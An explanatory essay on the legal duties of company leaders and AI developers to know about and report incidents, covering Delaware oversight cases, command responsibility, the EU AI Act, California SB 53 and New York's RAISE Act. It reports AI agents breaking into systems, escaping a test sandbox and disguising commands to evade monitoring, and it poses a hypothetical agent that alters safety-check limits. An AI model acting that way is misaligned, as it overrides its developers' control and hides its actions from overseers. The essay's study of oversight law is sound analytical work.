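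## What laws and voluntary commitments require leaders to know and report

OpenAI's on-call staff found the agents' message board in June 2026, but the company says its leaders did not understand what it meant. After many accidents, leaders can truthfully say something similar. Courts then have to decide whether those leaders are responsible anyway, which depends largely on how hard the law expected them to look for problems.

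### Company directors in Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so Delaware's judges decide how closely directors must monitor them. The judges once required little. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the state's supreme court held that directors needed no system for detecting wrongdoing until something made them suspicious.

*In re Caremark* (1996) raised the standard for directors. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system that brings them the information they need. Delaware's supreme court adopted his approach in 2006. Shareholders can now sue directors who made no attempt to set up such a system, or who had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

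In either case, the shareholders must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, and Delaware lets companies protect directors from paying damages for it. Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, and he approved a settlement in which Caremark's directors paid nothing.

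In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after listeria in the company's ice cream killed three people in 2015. The shareholder had obtained the board's records and alleged that it had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received several years of bad inspections and positive listeria tests, but the minutes did not show that any of this had reached the board. The directors replied that managers followed food regulations and briefed them on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream.

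In 2021 a Delaware judge let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the judge found it plausible that the directors had failed to treat the first crash as a warning.

The McDonald's decision of January 2023 extended the duty of oversight to officers, the executives below the board. Shareholders accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that officers must gather information about their own areas and either deal with serious warnings or report them upward, though, as with directors, a plaintiff must prove bad faith. He later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the problem. The officers' duty may matter more for reporting lines than the directors' duty, because executives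 like the contractor's regional manager usually hear about a danger first.

Courts dismiss most oversight claims early, and the rest usually settle. Blue Bell's case settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Critics therefore say that the duty sounds much stricter than it is. A board can protect itself by putting safety on every agenda and never asking a difficult question. The damages also go to the company, so a passenger's family gets nothing from them. Defenders of the bad-faith rule usually argue that careful people would refuse to join boards if they could lose their houses over an employee's mistake.

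### Military commanders

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes by troops under his effective control if he knew about them or, in the circumstances, "should have known". Prosecutors must also prove that he did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or punish the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities, and that the crimes resulted from his failure to control his troops properly.

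Civilian superiors have more protection than military commanders. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A minister who received no reports therefore has a better defence than a general who received none, since the general may have been at fault for not asking.

The case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, shows how hard it is to apply the rule to a distant commander. His militia murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The court convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, but appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it is to investigate troops in another country. Some lawyers object that "should have known" lets a court convict a negligent commander of atrocities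 he did not want. Critics of the acquittal fear that commanders can now escape conviction by staying at a distance and ordering weak inquiries.

### Wilful blindness

A chief executive who deliberately avoids learning about a problem has a weaker defence than one who is careless. The US Supreme Court set out the test for deliberate ignorance in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong company had copied a French firm's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it was a copy. The court treated the company as if it had known about the French firm's patent.

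To prove wilful blindness, a plaintiff or prosecutor must show that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately acted to avoid learning it. Suppose the mowing contractor's chief executive suspects that half her guards are worn and tells managers never to send her photographs of them. She is wilfully blind, but she wouldn't be if she had never thought about guards, however badly she ran the company. Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in dissent that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and that judges should not treat it as knowledge where Congress required actual knowledge. Wilful blindness is also hard to prove in practice, because somebody who avoids written reports probably doesn't write down her suspicions either.

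### Presidential findings

US law requires the president to know about covert operations in advance. In 1974 Congress first required the president to approve CIA operations personally, and it tightened the rules in 1991 after the Iran-Contra affair. The president must now sign a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency he can decide orally, but somebody must record the decision at once and the written finding must follow within 48 hours. He cannot approve an operation retroactively. Reagan had tried this in December 1985, signing a finding for an arms shipment the CIA had already helped to deliver, and Poindexter later destroyed the signed copy.

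Proof is simpler here than under the other rules, since an investigator can check whether the president signed the finding before the operation. The finding leaves little room for plausible deniability, because subordinates who act without one are breaking the law even if the president would have agreed. The main criticism is that the law doesn't define how soon the president must notify Congress's intelligence committees if he doesn't do so before an operation starts, as he normally should. It only requires him to notify them "in a timely fashion". An AI developer could borrow the idea by requiring a named executive to sign before staff run a hacking test with safeguards switched off.

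### Europe's reporting duty

Laws on AI developers mostly require the company to report incidents to the government, and don't address what an executive knew. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, providers of these models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

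The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Act does not set a deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed does. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the limit as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, counted from when the company becomes aware. The limit is five days for cybersecurity breaches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the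 Future of Life Institute's summary of the code (2025). It must also watch the news for incidents and give outsiders a way to report them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make lawyers less inclined to hold one back.

#### How serious is serious?

Neither the Act nor the code makes clear whether a company must report agents that misbehave without doing measurable harm. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had made 14,666 edits to the dormant German wiki between 11 May and 2 July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Nobody showed that the agents had stolen anything. OpenAI reported the edits to the Commission, but the Commission would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether the report came without undue delay. A Commission spokesman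 had confirmed receiving it more than a week before Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* said that OpenAI had not reported the edits at all, so Euractiv's claim is probably wrong.

Euractiv also describes a case that OpenAI had not formally reported by mid-September. Researchers said that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a site that hosts software packages, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. If a company reports only what it has confirmed, the AI Office will hear less about incidents the company doesn't understand well.

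#### Models the developer never released

A bigger gap concerns models that a company has not released. Article 55's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, in a passage that Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover such incidents.

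A Commission official disagreed, telling Punto Informatico in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules will not be applied during testing but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. This is a sensible aim for a safety law, but it is harder to find in the Act's text, because the exclusion depends on whether the developer has released the model, and an escape is not a release. A better argument for the official's view is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act treats separately. OpenAI could reply that it never meant to test anything outside its sandbox.

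Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, called the question open and offered another way to bring internal models under the Act, which covers a provider that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU. He reads this as covering a company that uses an unreleased model for its everyday work, but not one that is still testing the model, or that built and uses it solely for scientific research. This reading would help with a model that writes code in a Dublin office, but less with an experiment in California. Because the argument is about AI systems, it also needs a further step to cover the models in Article 55.

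Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July incidents before announcing them, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. The dispute over what must be reported has therefore mattered less for those incidents than it may for one that a company would rather keep quiet.

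#### What the Commission has done

By 1 September 2026 the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

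By mid-October the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that an investigation could follow.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's law avoids the European dispute because it applies whether or not the developer has released the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must cover their internal use of models and the danger that a model evades their oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services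 a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
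- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law sets the level at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

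Under these definitions, a developer must report a loss of control that breaks someone's arm, but not one that causes $900 million of damage if nobody was hurt and no model deceived the developer. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so it would count only under the last heading, which covers deception. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands, but it is debatable whether that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

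California's fine for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The European maximum for a company with $20 billion in sales is $600 million. If that company thinks a hidden incident has a one in ten chance of being discovered, its expected fine is at most $100,000 in California and $60 million in Europe.

#### Employees who report

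California also protects employees who warn about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, whether they go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. If an employee shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another department must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside evaluators get no protection.

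Large developers must let these employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on how it has responded. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This strengthens Delaware's oversight duty because a director who has received a specific warning cannot claim she was never told, so shareholders only have to show that she ignored it. If OpenAI's two employees had used this channel instead of emailing executives, the board should have heard about their warning within three months.

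The public will learn much less, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law and, from 2027, the emergency office will publish only an anonymized annual summary. Companies write more freely when competitors and hackers can't read their reports, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone acted on them.

#### Shorter deadlines and audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions largely follow California's, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. They will report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

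Illinois's SB 315 adds audits of developers, which could reveal incidents that a developer has missed or decided not to report. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that these audits will work better if the developer cannot choose its auditor and if someone repeats a sample of the auditor's checks.

Companies listed in the United States must also tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and describe each year how their board oversees such risks. In May 2026 CB Financial Services, a bank's parent company, disclosed under these rules that unauthorised AI software had exposed customers' data, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The rules would apply to OpenAI if it went public, but a break-in at another company might not be material to OpenAI's shareholders, even if it severely harmed that company.

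### What the companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce the accord. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and in October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force".

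A promise to have a board committee could still have legal effects. Blue Bell and Boeing had no board committee responsible for their main danger, which made it easier for shareholders to argue that the directors had not tried to oversee it. A developer with an AI safety committee can cite it in response to that argument, but every warning the committee receives is evidence of what its members knew. The promises would also have more legal force if a company wrote them into the safety plan it publishes under California law, since the state can fine a large developer that does not follow its own plan.

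In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators a place inside it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Virkkunen has pointed out that the AI Act already requires companies to use outside experts to test very capable models, but testers who visit before a release do not see what happens between visits.

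An embedded evaluator could have asked about the message board in June, whereas METR and Redwood's reviewers arrived after the attack and looked only at the dates OpenAI had chosen. How much embedding evaluators helps depends on their terms of access. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish, has no right to contact a regulator and can be removed at any time is not much more independent than an employee, and in California she has less legal protection. Outsiders can test the pledges by asking who the evaluators are, which training runs they can see and whom they may tell without the company's permission.

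### Australia

Information Age reports that Australia's government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027 and that the Medicare breach has strengthened the case for it. A reporting duty with a fixed deadline would address OpenAI's 29-day delay in telling anyone in Australia. Officials told the minister in a written briefing in September that the breach had no regulatory implications.

Lawmakers will also need to decide when the public is told. The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia told the minister's office he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. He may have wanted time to secure the system, but a breach can also embarrass a government. If the company reports only to the agency whose system was breached, both may prefer to say nothing.

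### One incident, found two months later

Suppose a large Californian developer is testing an agent built on one of its unreleased models. On 1 February 2027 the agent breaks into the mowing contractor's maintenance system and raises the limit for guard checks from 200 hours to 300. The developer's engineers find this in an old log on 1 April. The contractor works in California, New York and Germany. The table shows who must be told, first if nobody has been hurt and then if a stone from a mower with an unchecked guard has broken a German cyclist's arm.

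| Who must hear | Nobody hurt | Cyclist hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Police or a safety agency | By 2 April, if mowers with dangerous guards are still running | By 2 April, on the same condition |
| New York's new office | Probably only if the agent deceived its developer and this raised catastrophic risk | By 4 April |
| EU AI Office | By 6 April under the code's limit for cybersecurity breaches, if the Act applies | By 6 April for the breach and 16 April for the injury, if the Act applies |
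| California's emergency office | Only if the agent deceived its developer and this raised catastrophic risk | By 16 April |
| The contractor and the cyclist | No duty under Article 55 or SB 53 | No duty under Article 55 or SB 53 |

The 24-hour rule in the first row applies only to a critical safety incident. If nobody has been hurt and the agent has deceived nobody, the developer could argue that it has no such incident to report, even with dangerous mowers on the road. Neither law gives the contractor a right to a warning, even though it could call the mowers back in an hour. Other laws might require one, for example if the agent had copied customers' personal data. The developer should phone the contractor on 1 April, before working out what else it needs to do.

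The deadlines all start at discovery, so the two months before it don't count, but none specifies who in the company must make the discovery. Ordinary agency law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so the deadlines probably start when the engineers understand the log, even if the chief executive doesn't hear until 20 April. If an engineer had seen the break-in on 3 February and told nobody, the developer might already have missed most of the deadlines. Executives therefore have a strong reason to make sure that engineers escalate quickly.

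It also gives them a reason not to search old logs, because no deadline starts until somebody discovers an incident. OpenAI's search costs more than $500,000 a day, so two days cost as much as California's maximum fine for hiding an incident. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by requiring large developers to search their agents' logs at regular intervals and have an outsider check a sample. In this example, a monthly search would have found the break-in by early March.
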